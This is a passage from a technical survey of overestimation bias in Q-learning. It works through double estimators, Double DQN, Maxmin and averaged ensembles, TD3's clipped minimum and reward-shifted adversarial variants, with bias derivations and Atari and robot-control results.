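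Their example has two states. In state 1, every action gives a reward of 1 and returns to state 1, so with γ = 0.99 the state has a value of 100. In state 0, the agent can stay for a reward of 1.1 or leave for state 1 for a reward of 1. Staying forever has a value of 110 and leaving has a value of 100. The errors lie between −1 and 1, which is far too small to make leaving look better than staying.

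Even so, the expected update has three fixed points, meaning values that it leaves unchanged:

| Value of state 0 | Probability of choosing to stay |
|---|---|
| 100.162 | 62.2% |
| 101.159 | 92.9% |
| 110 | 100% |

At the lowest of these, the target for staying is 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.162 = 100.26, and the target for leaving is 100. The difference of 0.26 is small next to the noise, so the learner picks staying only 62.2 per cent of the time. The average value of its choice is therefore 100 + 0.622 × 0.26 = 100.162, the same value used to compute the target for staying. The full advantage of staying comes only from staying every time, so it never appears in the targets of a learner that keeps switching between the two actions.

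The middle value, 101.159, is a threshold. Expected updates move a value slightly above it up to 110 and a value slightly below it down to 100.162. A learner that starts with all its values at zero ends up at 100.162. Random fluctuations could still push it over the threshold. Ren and colleagues compare the poor fixed points to saddle points in optimization, where progress is slow but possible.

They also proved that every fixed point of the double estimator is the true value of some randomized policy, so it can never exceed the optimum. The figure of 100.162 is exactly what an agent would earn by staying 62.2 per cent of the time.

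The ordinary maximum does worse in the same example. State 1 has two equally good actions, so the compounded bias raises its value from 100 to about 133. Leaving then looks better than the 110 that staying is really worth. With the maximum, the same equations have a single fixed point, where both states have values of about 133 and the learner picks staying only 60 per cent of the time. With the double estimator, the correct solution is one of the fixed points that learning can reach.

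This difference comes from the non-expansion property. With noise of a fixed distribution, the expected maximum is a non-expansion, so its fixed point is unique. Ren and colleagues left open whether the fixed point is unique for Q-learning in general. The double estimator lacks the property, because raising an action's value also raises the chance of choosing it, and the expected output can rise by more than the input. Ren and colleagues address this by setting a lower bound on the target, using a second value estimate from a simplified model of the task. This improved both learning speed and final scores on Atari games.

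### Double DQN

A DQN already has two networks, the online network with weights θ and the target network with weights θ⁻. Double DQN uses the online network to choose the action and the target network to evaluate it:

y = r + γ Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′,a′;θ); θ⁻).

Double DQN changes nothing else in the algorithm and needs no extra parameters. Suppose the target network values two actions at 5.0 and 4.6, while the online network values them at 4.7 and 4.9. DQN uses 5.0 in its target. Double DQN selects the second action, which the online network values more highly, and uses the target network's value for it, 4.6. For any given pair of networks, the Double DQN target never exceeds the DQN target, because DQN always uses the target network's highest value.

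The scores that Van Hasselt and colleagues published in 2015 are of historical interest now, but the comparison was clean because Double DQN ran with settings that other researchers had tuned for DQN. On their scale, random play scores 0 per cent and a human tester scores 100 per cent. In one evaluation, each episode began with up to 30 steps of doing nothing and lasted five minutes. In the other, the agent took over from 100 points in a human expert's game and played for up to 30 minutes.

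| Normalized score on 49 games | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op starts, median | 93.5% | 114.7% | – |
| No-op starts, mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | – |
| Human starts, median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Human starts, mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

The relative gain was larger with human starts, where an agent cannot rely on a memorized sequence of moves. However, results varied widely between games. With no-op starts, Double DQN scored higher than DQN on 30 games and lower on 18, and both scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Switching from DQN to Double DQN raised the score from 233 to 617 per cent on Road Runner and from 17 to 397 per cent on Double Dunk, but lowered it from 63 to 21 per cent on Centipede.

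The method is weakest just after the learner copies θ into θ⁻, which happens every 10,000 steps. The two networks are then identical, so both rank the same action highest and the target is the plain maximum again. The networks drift apart over the 2,500 gradient steps until the next copy. In the tuned version, Van Hasselt and colleagues tripled this interval to reduce overestimation further. They also lowered the exploration rate and gave all the actions a shared bias term in the last layer, so the gain from 88.4 to 116.7 per cent does not measure the effect of the longer interval alone.

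Even just before the online network's weights are copied to it, the target network is an older version of the online network. Both have learned from largely the same replay buffer, so if one overrates an action because of a gap in the data, the other probably does too. The double estimator's guarantee requires the two estimators' errors to be unrelated, which explains why Double DQN still overestimates.

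Reversing the roles, so that the target network chooses the action and the online network evaluates it, also separates choice from evaluation. However, this variant is less stable than DQN or Double DQN because the values in its targets change with every gradient step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) is mainly about stability. The triad is the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy learning and function approximation, which can make value estimates diverge. In the paper's experiments, bootstrapping from a separate network and reducing overestimation each made unrealistic values much rarer. Larger networks were more unstable, except when they used double Q-learning.

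### Double learning inside Rainbow

Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined Double DQN with five other extensions of DQN and reached a median score of 223 per cent on 57 games with no-op starts. They then removed one component at a time. Removing either multi-step targets or the replay method that favours surprising transitions caused a large drop. Removing double Q-learning barely changed the median, as double Q-learning helped in some games and hurt in others.

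Other parts of Rainbow already limited its value estimates, which may explain why this result seems to contradict those from 2015. Rainbow predicts a probability distribution over returns that covers only the range from −10 to 10. Actual returns were often above 10, so the agent underestimated them with or without double Q-learning. Hessel and colleagues suggest that this ceiling offset the upward bias, and that double Q-learning might matter more with a wider range.

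Rainbow's three-step targets probably helped too. They add up three real rewards before using an estimate, so the learner takes one maximum every three steps. With γ = 0.99, the factor that multiplies the bias of each backup falls from 99 to γ³/(1 − γ³), or about 33. The ablation therefore shows that double learning added little to an agent with these other restraints, but it doesn't show how much double learning does without them.

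A later ablation in simulated robot control had similar results. *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (2022) found that removing any one of three Rainbow components generally did not lower final rewards much, although double Q-learning helped on Humanoid, one of the harder tasks.

### Training two Q-functions

Fifteen years after the tabular algorithm, Nagarajan and colleagues built a deep version that really trains two Q-functions. Their Deep Double Q-learning (DDQL) has weights θ₁ and θ₂ and a target copy of each. The target for the first Q-function is

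y₁ = r + γ Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′,a′;θ₁⁻); θ₂⁻),

and the target for the second has the indices 1 and 2 exchanged. Each function thus learns from the other's evaluations, which they call reciprocal bootstrapping. Both networks in the target are frozen copies. In Double DQN the online network makes the choice, so the chosen action can change after any gradient step, whereas DDQL's targets stay fixed until the next copy.

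A learning step works as follows:

1. The agent acts ε-greedily on the average of the two Q-functions and stores the transition in a single replay buffer.
2. Every eight steps, it draws two separate batches of 32 transitions, one for each Q-function.
3. It computes y₁ for one batch and y₂ for the other, adds the two losses, and updates both functions at once.
4. After every 7,500 updates, it refreshes both target copies.

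Double DQN updates its one Q-function every four steps, so it and Deep Double Q-learning make the same total number of Q-function updates. Deep Double Q-learning's two Q-functions start from identical weights and diverge because they are trained on different batches.

Nagarajan and colleagues tried three architectures, which differ in how much the two functions share. They ran each one, and Double DQN, on 57 Atari games with five random seeds per game. Their main measure was the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the human-normalized scores.

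| Version | What the two Q-functions share | Interquartile mean relative to Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DDQL | All layers except the output | +31% |
| Double-MLP | The convolutional layers | +32% |
| Double-network | Nothing | +23% |

Standard DDQL had a higher average score over all of training than Double DQN on 47 of the 57 games, and where it did worse, the gap was usually small. It overestimated less on 42 games. The extra computation made it 11 per cent slower than Double DQN, and the version with separate networks was 25 per cent slower.

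DDQL's lower bias could come simply from updating each function half as often, which gives errors less time to compound. When Nagarajan and colleagues doubled DDQL's update rate on a subset of 11 games, its scores fell, but it still overestimated less than Double DQN. They also halved Double DQN's update rate on all 57 games, and this did not improve its play. The lower rate therefore helps DDQL but does not fully explain its advantage.

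It is harder to say how much of the better play comes from the lower bias. DDQL also has steadier targets, which alone improved its scores in some games, and training two outputs on one set of hidden layers may help the network learn useful features. The comparison shows that DDQL as a whole beats Double DQN but, unlike the comparison between Double DQN and DQN, it does not isolate the effect of the double estimator.

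### How independent the two estimates should be

The version with two separate networks comes closest to the original double estimator, and it often underestimated. The two-action example shows why. Suppose that B's errors are an exact copy of A's with probability c, and independent of them otherwise. For gaps between 0 and 2, the average bias is then

c/2 − g/4.

The estimate has the bias of the maximum when c = 1 (a full copy) and that of the double estimator when c = 0 (full independence). With a gap of 1, the two biases cancel at c = ½. Shared layers make the errors of the two Q-functions similar, which corresponds to a higher c. Fully separate networks lower c, and the estimate can then fall below the true value wherever the actions differ in value. Consistent with this, the measured estimates were generally highest for DDQL, lower for the double-MLP version, and lowest for the double-network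 version.

DDQL can also train its two functions on separate data. In standard DDQL, the two batches come from one buffer, so over time both functions learn from many of the same transitions. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore tested two buffers of half the usual size, with each new transition going at random to one of them. On the 11-game subset, this brought DDQL's average overestimation closer to zero but slightly lowered scores. With separate networks, using two buffers pushed the estimates down further, and play became much worse.

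A likely reason is that each function now has only half as much experience to learn from. Functions that share hidden layers still learn their features from all the data, while two networks with separate buffers must each learn everything from half of it. Greater independence removes the covariance between choice and evaluation, but it also increases the errors, which leads to more wrong choices.

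The bias is zero at c = g/2, where g is the gap between the actions. If the errors are ±σ instead of ±1, the bias is zero at c = g/(2σ), as long as g is less than 2σ. No single degree of independence can therefore remove the bias in every state. Two recent methods try to adjust the degree of independence.

### Mixing single and double targets

Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, vary the mixture from one update to the next. Their starting point is a state in which all k actions have the same average reward, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. After N tries of each action, the value that Q-learning passes back is too high by at least

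γσ √(ln k) / √(πN ln 2).

With 18 actions tried 100 times each, σ = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is about 0.11, and halving it takes four times as much data. If one route leads to a noisy state and another to a quiet one, the maximum inflates the noisy route's estimated value much more. Elsewhere in the same task, the double estimator may underestimate a good route. A learner that always uses the same rule can therefore fail in one of these places.

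To find out where the noise is, ADDQ uses distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of only its mean. It keeps two such estimates, A and B. For the action being updated, it compares the variance of the return with the average variance over all actions in that state. The next state's value in the target for A is then

β A(s′,a*) + (1 − β) B(s′,a*),

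where a* is the best action according to A. The weight β is 0.75 if the relative variance is below 0.75, 0.25 if it is above 1.25, and 0.5 in between. High variance thus moves the target towards the double estimator. This is the direction that the formula c = g/(2σ) suggests, since more noise calls for more independence.

The variance is an imperfect guide to the bias because it includes the task's own randomness, which never goes away, even though the bias it causes shrinks as data accumulate. Comparing actions shows where the bias is likely to be worse, but not how large it is. The thresholds are set by hand, and Döring and colleagues used the same ones throughout.

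They proved that the tabular version converges and tested deep versions on ten Atari games with ten seeds each. ADDQ scored better overall than both the single and the double estimator, and unlike them it never failed completely on a game. On five simulated robot tasks it again improved on both, but fell far short of clipped double Q-learning, which uses the smaller of two estimates. Overestimation is more severe in those tasks, and a mixture of single and double targets may not lower the values enough.

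The other method adjusts the mixture through the number of candidate actions. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, use one Q-function to select the K actions with the highest values. The target uses the other Q-function's maximum over those K actions. With K = 1 this is Double Q-learning, and when K equals the number of actions, the target uses an ordinary maximum. At intermediate values of K, the maximum picks up some of the second function's positive errors, which offsets the downward bias.

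They call the method action intersection and designed it for large action sets. Their simplest test has a single state, to which every action returns, and rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The correct value of every action is 0, and γ is 0.95. After 10,000 steps, the highest estimates were:

| Actions | Q-learning | Double Q-learning | K = 4 | K = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32.8 | −40.2 | −2.4 | 8.1 |
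| 60 | 36.7 | −48.9 | −9.9 | 3.5 |
| 80 | 39.6 | −53.5 | −14.9 | −0.6 |

The negative estimates for Double Q-learning are surprising, because the double estimator should have no bias when all actions are equally good. A likely explanation is the way the agent collects data. It mostly takes the action with the highest average over the two tables, and keeps taking it until its estimates fall. An action that is overestimated in table A can therefore go uncorrected only if its estimate in table B is low. Table A then selects such actions and table B evaluates them, so the errors of the two tables are no longer independent. The roulette experiment fits this explanation, since it updated every action equally often and showed no significant underestimation. With γ = 0.95, compounding multiplies the bias of each backup by 19, so a bias of only about −2 per backup is enough to produce an estimate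 of −40.

The best K in this test rose slowly with the number of actions, from 3 for 20 actions to 6 for 80, and hardly depended on the noise. Li and colleagues also offer a proof that some K removes the bias entirely, but it treats the probabilities that depend on K as if they could take any value, even though K is a whole number. In the table, the bias becomes small but doesn't reach zero.

Li and colleagues tested the deep version on six small video games, with the number of actions multiplied by 20 or 40. With the best K for each game, action intersection beat all eight rival methods on every game. On Asterix it scored 8.60 with K = 3 but only 0.98 with K = 2, while the best rival, plain DQN, scored 5.61. The margins probably overstate the method's advantage, because Li and colleagues chose K by trying every value from 2 to 8 on the same games, while the rivals ran with fixed recommended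 settings. They leave choosing K automatically for future work.

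## Maxmin DQN: the minimum over several networks as an opponent's move

The double estimator lowers the target by evaluating each action with estimates that did not choose it. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, proposed another way to lower it. Their learner keeps N sets of action-value estimates, Q₁ to Q_N, and uses only the smallest estimate for each action:

y = r + γ maxₐ′ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′,a′).

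The maximum still tends to select actions with positive errors, but an action now gets a high value only if all N estimates for it are high. With N = 1, the target is the same as in ordinary Q-learning.

At each step, the agent acts ε-greedily on the minimum of its N estimates and stores the transition in a replay buffer. It then picks one of the N functions at random and trains it on a random batch. Training on different batches makes the functions' errors partly independent. Maxmin DQN, the deep version, uses N networks and a target copy of each. It makes as many gradient updates as DQN because only one network learns at a time, but it must evaluate N networks to compute each target.

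### How the number of networks sets the bias

Lan and colleagues calculated the bias with Thrun and Schwartz's model of independent, uniform errors, here between −τ and τ, for M equally good actions. Before discounting, the average error of the maxmin value is

τ(1 − 2t), where t is the product of k/(k + 1/N) for k = 1 to M.

The published formula has an extra factor γ because it gives the bias of the whole target.

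The proof extends the one for a single network. Rescale every error to a number between 0 and 1. For one action, all N rescaled errors exceed u with probability (1 − u)ᴺ, so the smallest is at most u with probability 1 − (1 − u)ᴺ. The largest of the M minima is at most u with probability [1 − (1 − u)ᴺ]ᴹ. Its average is one minus the integral of this probability from u = 0 to u = 1. Substituting v = 1 − u turns the integral into

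t = ∫₀¹ (1 − vᴺ)ᴹ dv.

Undoing the rescaling gives 2τ(1 − t) − τ = τ(1 − 2t). Integration by parts shows that each additional action multiplies the integral by M/(M + 1/N), where M is the new number of actions, and this yields the product.

Take two actions and τ = 1. With one network, t = 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and the bias is +1/3, as in Thrun and Schwartz's formula. With two networks, t = 2/3 × 4/5 = 8/15 and the bias is −1/15. The formula gives these values for larger cases:

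| Actions | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.33 | −0.07 | −0.29 | −0.42 | −0.52 |
| 4 | +0.60 | +0.19 | −0.07 | −0.24 | −0.35 |
| 18 | +0.89 | +0.59 | +0.33 | +0.13 | −0.02 |

Two networks cancel most of the bias when there are two actions, but five are needed for the 18 actions of a full Atari joystick. As the number of networks N grows further, the bias approaches −τ.

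These figures hold only when all actions are tied. If one action is so much better than the others that the maximum always selects it, the bias is the average of the smallest of N errors, which is −τ(N − 1)/(N + 1). For five networks this is −0.67τ. An agent with 18 actions and five networks would be almost unbiased in states where the choice of action hardly matters, but much too pessimistic in states where one action is clearly best. The same game can contain both kinds of state, so no single N is right for every state. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) is a later attempt to set the level of bias precisely with one hyperparameter.

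Using more estimators also has a price if they have to divide a fixed amount of data between them. Lan and colleagues compared the variance of the minimum with that of a single estimate trained on all the data. The ratio is

12N² / ((N + 1)²(N + 2)).

The variance ratio is 1.33 for two estimators and 1.19 for five, and it first falls below 1 at eight. But by the bias formula, eight estimators are unbiased only when about 160 actions are tied, so with 18 actions, removing the bias means accepting a somewhat higher variance. Maxmin DQN's networks share one buffer, which gives each network more data but makes their errors more alike, and if the errors were identical, taking the minimum would have no effect.

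### Averaging past networks

An earlier method combines several networks by taking their mean. Anschel, Baram and Shimkin (2016), in *Averaged-DQN*, kept the K most recent target networks and took the maximum over their average:

y = r + γ maxₐ′ (1/K) Σₖ Q(s′,a′;θₖ).

Only one network needs training, because the others are its own earlier versions.

Averaging shrinks the errors, but the maximum still picks out the positive ones. In the tie between two actions with τ = 1, averaging two independent estimates lowers the bias from 0.33 to 0.23, and averaging fifteen lowers it to about 0.08. Lan and colleagues point out that averaging never brings the bias to zero, whereas taking the minimum of just two estimates already makes it slightly negative.

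The main argument for averaging past networks is that it reduces the variance of errors that build up through bootstrapping. Anschel and colleagues analysed a corridor of states that the agent walks through in one direction. Each state's estimate contains a new error of its own plus the discounted errors of the states after it. Averaging past networks averages these later errors once for every backup they pass through. With K = 2, the variance of an error that starts one state ahead falls to 37.5 per cent of its original value, and that of an error two states ahead falls to 31 per cent. Training two networks in parallel and averaging them would reduce both only to 50 per cent.

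The calculation assumes that successive networks have uncorrelated errors. Each network actually starts from the weights of the previous one, so the real reduction is probably smaller. The results on three Atari games were nevertheless large. These are average scores after 120 million frames, over seven runs:

| Game | DQN | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 245 | 382 | 382 | – |
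| Seaquest | 3,775 | 5,740 | 9,962 | 10,475 |
| Asterix | 196 | 6,960 | 8,008 | 8,365 |

Asterix is one of the games in which van Hasselt and colleagues saw DQN's estimates explode. DQN's final score there was below random play's 210, and averaging prevented the collapse. The value estimates fell as K rose in all three games. Averaging also makes the targets steadier, so these results do not show how much of the gain comes from the lower bias. On Breakout, the standard deviation between runs fell from 125 to 20 with K = 5.

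### The minimum of two critics

The best-known use of a minimum comes from robot control, where actions are continuous quantities such as joint torques. A network cannot list a value for every possible action, so actor-critic methods train two kinds of network. The critic estimates Q(s,a) for any action given as input, and the actor outputs one action for each state. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate for its action.

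No formula here contains a maximum over actions, yet the overestimation returns. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that an actor that climbs the critic's estimates also climbs its errors. Their adaptation of Double DQN hardly helped, because the actor changes so slowly that the current and target networks are nearly the same. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the target

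y = r + γ min( Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′) ), with a′ = π(s′) + ε.

Here π is a target copy of the actor, Q₁ and Q₂ are the target copies of the critics, and ε is small random noise that stops the actor from exploiting narrow peaks in the estimates. Taking this minimum is called clipped double Q-learning.

TD3 takes the minimum at one action, which the actor has already chosen. Maxmin takes it at every action and chooses afterwards. Suppose two networks give these values:

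| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 2 |
| Right | 3 | 4 |

- The ordinary maximum over network 1 is 5.
- Averaging gives 3.5 for both actions, so the maximum is 3.5.
- Maxmin compares the minima, 2 for left and 3 for right, and returns 3.
- Clipped double Q-learning, with left as the action that network 1 favours, returns 2.

For any given set of networks, the clipped value never exceeds the maxmin value, because Maxmin takes its maximum over all actions, including the actor's.

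Fujimoto and colleagues accept that this target may be too low. They argue that underestimates do less harm than overestimates because the actor avoids actions with low values and so does not spread the error. The minimum also tends to be lower where the critics' errors are larger, which steers the actor towards states with more reliable estimates. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021), however, treats the underestimation in TD3 as a fault to correct. TD3 is still in use; for example, part of the thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on it.

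An ablation measured what the minimum contributes to TD3. The scores are average returns over ten runs:

| Task | TD3 | TD3 without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |

On Ant, the agent learns to walk well with the minimum and barely learns without it. On HalfCheetah, the minimum makes no clear difference, since the 260-point gap is small compared with the variation between runs.

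### When overestimation helps

Lan and colleagues designed a small problem to show why the effect of the bias depends on the task. They adapted Sutton and Barto's example, where a right turn ends the episode with no reward and a left turn leads to a state with noisy rewards. In their version, that second state has eight actions, and each gives a random reward within 1 of the same mean μ. Changing only μ, from −0.1 to +0.1, turns going left from a mistake into the best choice.

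The agent takes a random action 10 per cent of the time, so after perfect learning it goes left in 5 per cent of episodes when μ is negative and in 95 per cent when μ is positive. The results, averaged over 5,000 runs, reversed with the sign:

- With μ = −0.1, every method found the best policy. Double Q-learning was fastest, followed by Maxmin with larger N, and Q-learning came last.
- With μ = +0.1, Q-learning was fastest. Maxmin with two, four, six or eight tables moved towards the best policy more slowly, and Double Q-learning settled on a worse one.

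Overestimation makes the agent visit the noisy state more often. The visits waste time if the state is bad, but either way they supply data that confirm or correct the estimate. An underestimate lacks this correction because the agent rarely returns to an action that looks bad. This weakens the argument for preferring underestimates in TD3, since they can last longer than overestimates even if they may spread less.

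Double Q-learning's estimates were too low in the tests of Li and colleagues because the agent collects its own data, which tends to leave the two tables with opposite errors. Double Q-learning probably failed in the positive case for the same reason.

Overestimation helped in this experiment because the noise happened to be in the better part of the problem. The designer of a real task usually doesn't know in advance where the noise lies, so the experiment doesn't show that a designer should want overestimation.

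Lan and colleagues also tested Maxmin in two experiments on harder problems. One used Mountain Car, a hill-climbing task in which each step gives an average reward of −1. They added Gaussian noise to this reward and ran each method 100 times. With little noise, Q-learning, Double Q-learning, averaging and Maxmin performed about equally. As the noise grew, Maxmin stayed much more stable than the others. At the highest noise level, Q-learning and averaging failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps, and Double Q-learning still had runs of more than 400 steps after many episodes.

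They then compared Maxmin DQN with DQN, Double DQN and Averaged-DQN on seven small video games and control tasks, running each method 20 times. Maxmin DQN did at least as well as the others on all seven. It finished clearly ahead on Lunar Lander, Pixelcopter and a simplified Asterix, although it learned more slowly on these three at first. On Pixelcopter and Asterix, larger values of N slowed early learning but improved the final score.

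The comparison favours Maxmin DQN and Averaged-DQN because their published curves use the best number of networks (from 2 to 9) for each game, while DQN and Double DQN have no such setting to tune. None of the seven tasks was a full Atari game.

### The network index as an opponent's move

Maxmin's target has the same form as the value of a game in which the agent moves first and an opponent replies. Lee and Lee (2023) made this connection exact in *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning Through Adversarial Behaviors* by adding an invented player to an ordinary one-player task. In each step, the agent chooses an action a, and the invented player chooses a number i between 1 and N. The choice of i does not affect the next state. The invented player tries to minimize the agent's total reward, so the two play a zero-sum Markov game.

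An action value in this game is Q(s,a,i). Since i takes N values, the table for the game is simply N ordinary tables side by side, and Q(s,a,i) is the estimate Qᵢ(s,a). The stage game of a state has a row for each action and a column for each estimator, like the table of two networks above. Minimax Q-learning, which Littman designed for real opponents, computes its target for an alternating game as

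y = r + γ maxₐ′ minⱼ Q(s′,a′,j).

This is the Maxmin target. Updating estimator i corresponds to learning from a step in which the opponent played i.

When the estimators disagree, the opponent picks the one with the lowest value for the action the agent chooses. If every estimator were exact, all the columns would be identical and the opponent's choice would make no difference. The correct action values therefore remain the solution of the game, and the opponent can affect only how the learner reaches them.

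Treating the update as a game lets us use existing convergence proofs. The minimum and the maximum are both non-expansions, so applying one after the other gives another non-expansion, and Littman and Szepesvári's theorem applies. Lan and colleagues had already proved convergence in a related way. Their proof covers any target built from several tables, provided that the rule is a non-expansion and reduces to the ordinary maximum when all the tables agree. Maxmin and averaging meet both conditions, but the double estimator fails because it is not a non-expansion.

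Lee and Lee also adapted the error bound that Lee had proved for minimax Q-learning. With a constant learning rate, the expected error falls exponentially to a residual level, which is lower for smaller learning rates. If the learner updates one randomly chosen table per step, each table is updated less often as N grows, so the guaranteed rate of convergence falls. The bound guarantees convergence, but because it limits the size of the error in either direction, it does not show that the method overestimates less than Q-learning.

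Taking the minimum over several networks addresses only the statistical fault of the maximum. In the earlier example of matching pennies, every column of exact estimates would contain 0.2 for heads and −0.2 for tails, so a Maxmin agent would show heads every time, just as a DQN would. To account for a real opponent, the columns would have to represent the opponent's actions instead of different estimates of the values of the agent's own actions.

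### Who moves first

Lee and Lee also tried the opposite order of moves, in which the opponent picks an estimator and the agent then picks the best action according to it:

y = r + γ minⱼ maxₐ′ Qⱼ(s′,a′).

They call this minmax Q-learning, a name easily confused with minimax Q-learning, the method for real opponents. In the table of two networks above, the largest values in the columns are 5 and 4, so the min-max value is 4, while the max-min value is 3.

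Max-min never exceeds min-max. For any action a and any estimator j,

minₖ Qₖ(a) ≤ Qⱼ(a) ≤ max_c Q_j(c),

where k runs over the estimators and c over the actions. The left-hand side does not depend on j, and the right-hand side does not depend on a. The inequality therefore still holds for the action that makes the left-hand side largest and the estimator that makes the right-hand side smallest. In terms of the game, whoever moves second can respond to the other player's move and so has the advantage.

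Lee and Lee infer that the max-min version tends to underestimate and the min-max version to overestimate. The order does determine which of the two targets is lower, but the sign of each bias also depends on the numbers of actions and estimators. The bias of min-max follows from the earlier formula by symmetry. Reversing the sign of every error turns the min-max over M actions and N estimators into a max-min with the two numbers exchanged, so the bias is −τ(1 − 2t) with M and N exchanged in t. For two estimators and τ = 1, the results are:

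| Tied actions | Ordinary maximum | Max-min | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.33 | −0.07 | +0.07 |
| 8 | +0.78 | +0.40 | +0.67 |
| 20 | +0.90 | +0.61 | +0.86 |
| 100 | +0.98 | +0.82 | +0.97 |

With two estimators and eight or more tied actions, both versions overestimate. With five estimators and two actions, even min-max underestimates, by 0.26. The table also shows that min-max is weak in large action sets. When each estimator has 100 noisy estimates, some are almost certainly close to the upper limit, so the opponent's choice of estimator hardly matters.

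### Constant reward shifts

The full method of Lee and Lee, dummy adversarial Q-learning or DAQ, gives the opponent's moves different payoffs. Whenever the learner updates estimator i, it adds a constant bᵢ to the reward. In the max-min version the target becomes

yᵢ = r + bᵢ + γ maxₐ′ minⱼ Qⱼ(s′,a′).

The constants can be positive or negative, fixed or random. Lee and Lee argue that the constants leave the best policy unchanged because they raise or lower the values of all actions in a state by the same amount.

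This is correct for a task that never ends. Once learning has converged, the opponent always picks the estimator with the lowest constant, b_min. Estimator i then differs from the true optimal values by

bᵢ + γ b_min/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.95 and constants of −5 and −10, the differences are −195 and −200 for every action. Lee and Lee give bᵢ/(1 − γ), or −100 and −200, which would be right if each estimator computed its targets only from its own values. Both formulas leave the ranking of the actions unchanged.

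In an episodic task, however, the learner receives the constant once per step, and some choices lead to longer episodes than others. A negative constant then acts as an extra penalty on every step and can change which policy is best.

The constants have a practical purpose when the learner updates all the estimators in every step. Without them, estimators that start from the same values receive the same updates and remain identical, so the minimum has no effect. Fixed constants make the estimators differ, but they do not give the opponent a real choice. Suppose b₁ is larger than b₂ and both tables start at zero. Each update moves the two tables towards targets that differ by exactly b₁ − b₂, so table 2 is never above table 1, and the opponent always plays 2. The target for table 2 is then

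r + b₂ + γ maxₐ′ Q₂(s′,a′),

which is ordinary Q-learning with a constant added to the reward. The minimum removes none of its maximisation bias. Random starting values or random constants would avoid this, and Lee and Lee recommend random constants for this kind of update, but the constants in their published tests were fixed.

If the learner updates one randomly chosen table at a time, the tables learn from different samples, and the opponent's choice can depend on their errors. A large gap between the constants can still outweigh those errors.

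Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, offer a different explanation of why such constants help. Adding b to every reward shifts the correct values by b/(1 − γ) but leaves the starting estimates unchanged. This is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and shifting every starting estimate by −b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, a constant of −10 is equivalent to starting every estimate 200 higher. The estimate for any action the agent tries then falls, so the agent turns to actions it has not tried yet. A positive constant keeps the agent close to what it already knows, which is useful when it has to learn from a fixed set of recorded data.

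In a grid maze, Sun and colleagues found that a negative constant made Q-learning much faster and worked better than an exploration bonus based on visit counts. Their learner had no invented opponent, so an improvement from DAQ could come from better exploration instead of a smaller maximisation bias.

### Tests with tables

Lee and Lee tested DAQ with two estimators on three small problems and averaged the main results over 10,000 runs. They compared it with Q-learning, Double Q-learning, and the max-min and min-max methods without constants. None of these methods used a shifted reward, so the tests do not separate the effect of the opponent from the effect of the constants.

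The first problem was van Hasselt's grid world, in which the shortest route to the goal takes five steps. They used two reward schemes:

| Scheme | Reward for an ordinary step | Reward for the final step |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the way | −12 or +10, equally likely | +5 |
| Noise at the goal | −1 | −35 or +45, equally likely |

Both have the same average rewards and differ only in where the noise is. The best policy earns 0.2 per step. When the noise was on the way, overestimation made wandering look attractive, and Q-learning stayed at about −1 per step. Minmax Q-learning did better, and constants of −5 and −10 improved it a lot. When the noise was at the goal, overestimation drew the agent toward the goal. Double Q-learning was the slowest method in this case, and minmax Q-learning was the best of those without constants. The constants again sped up learning.

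This is a second demonstration that overestimation can help or hurt depending on where the noise is. It is weaker evidence for DAQ, because the constants make the task easier. With the original rewards and γ = 0.95, going straight to the goal is worth 0.36 and wandering forever is worth −20. Subtracting 10 from the reward at every step changes these values to about −45 and −220. The gap grows from about 20 to 175, while the noise stays the same.

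The same problem affects the tests on Sutton and Barto's example, where Lee and Lee set γ = 1 and gave the noisy state 8, 20 or 100 actions. Their rewards averaged −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the constants were −1 and −2. Going right ends the episode after one step, so it incurs a constant once. Going left leads to a second step, so it incurs a constant twice. Once the opponent chooses the lower constant for the second step, going left is worse than going right by 2.1 instead of 0.1.

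With 8 actions, all the methods approached the correct rate of 5 per cent left turns. DAQ reached it by about episode 180, while Double Q-learning was still turning left too often. With 20 actions, DAQ turned left half the time at first, then reached the correct rate sooner than Double Q-learning. The delay fits the explanation based on starting values. Untried actions in the noisy state keep their starting value of zero, which is higher than the value of any tried action, so the largest value there stays at zero. Left and right turns then have the same target until the agent has tried every action in that state.

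With 100 actions, minmax Q-learning was so slow that Lee and Lee left it out of the plot, as expected from its bias of 0.97 in the table above. The fastest method was the version of DAQ that updates both tables at every step. With fixed constants and tables that start at zero, this version learns the same values as ordinary Q-learning with 2 subtracted from every reward, so its speed is evidence that the reward shift helps, not that the opponent does.

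Changing the average reward to +0.1 makes the left turn correct. Constants of −1 and −2 would then make the left turn look worse than the right turn by 1.9. When Lee and Lee tried constants of many sizes in this version, positive ones slowed learning, and the most effective negative ones were around −0.01, which is too small to reverse the order of the two turns. In the test with a decreasing learning rate, minmax Q-learning without constants performed best.

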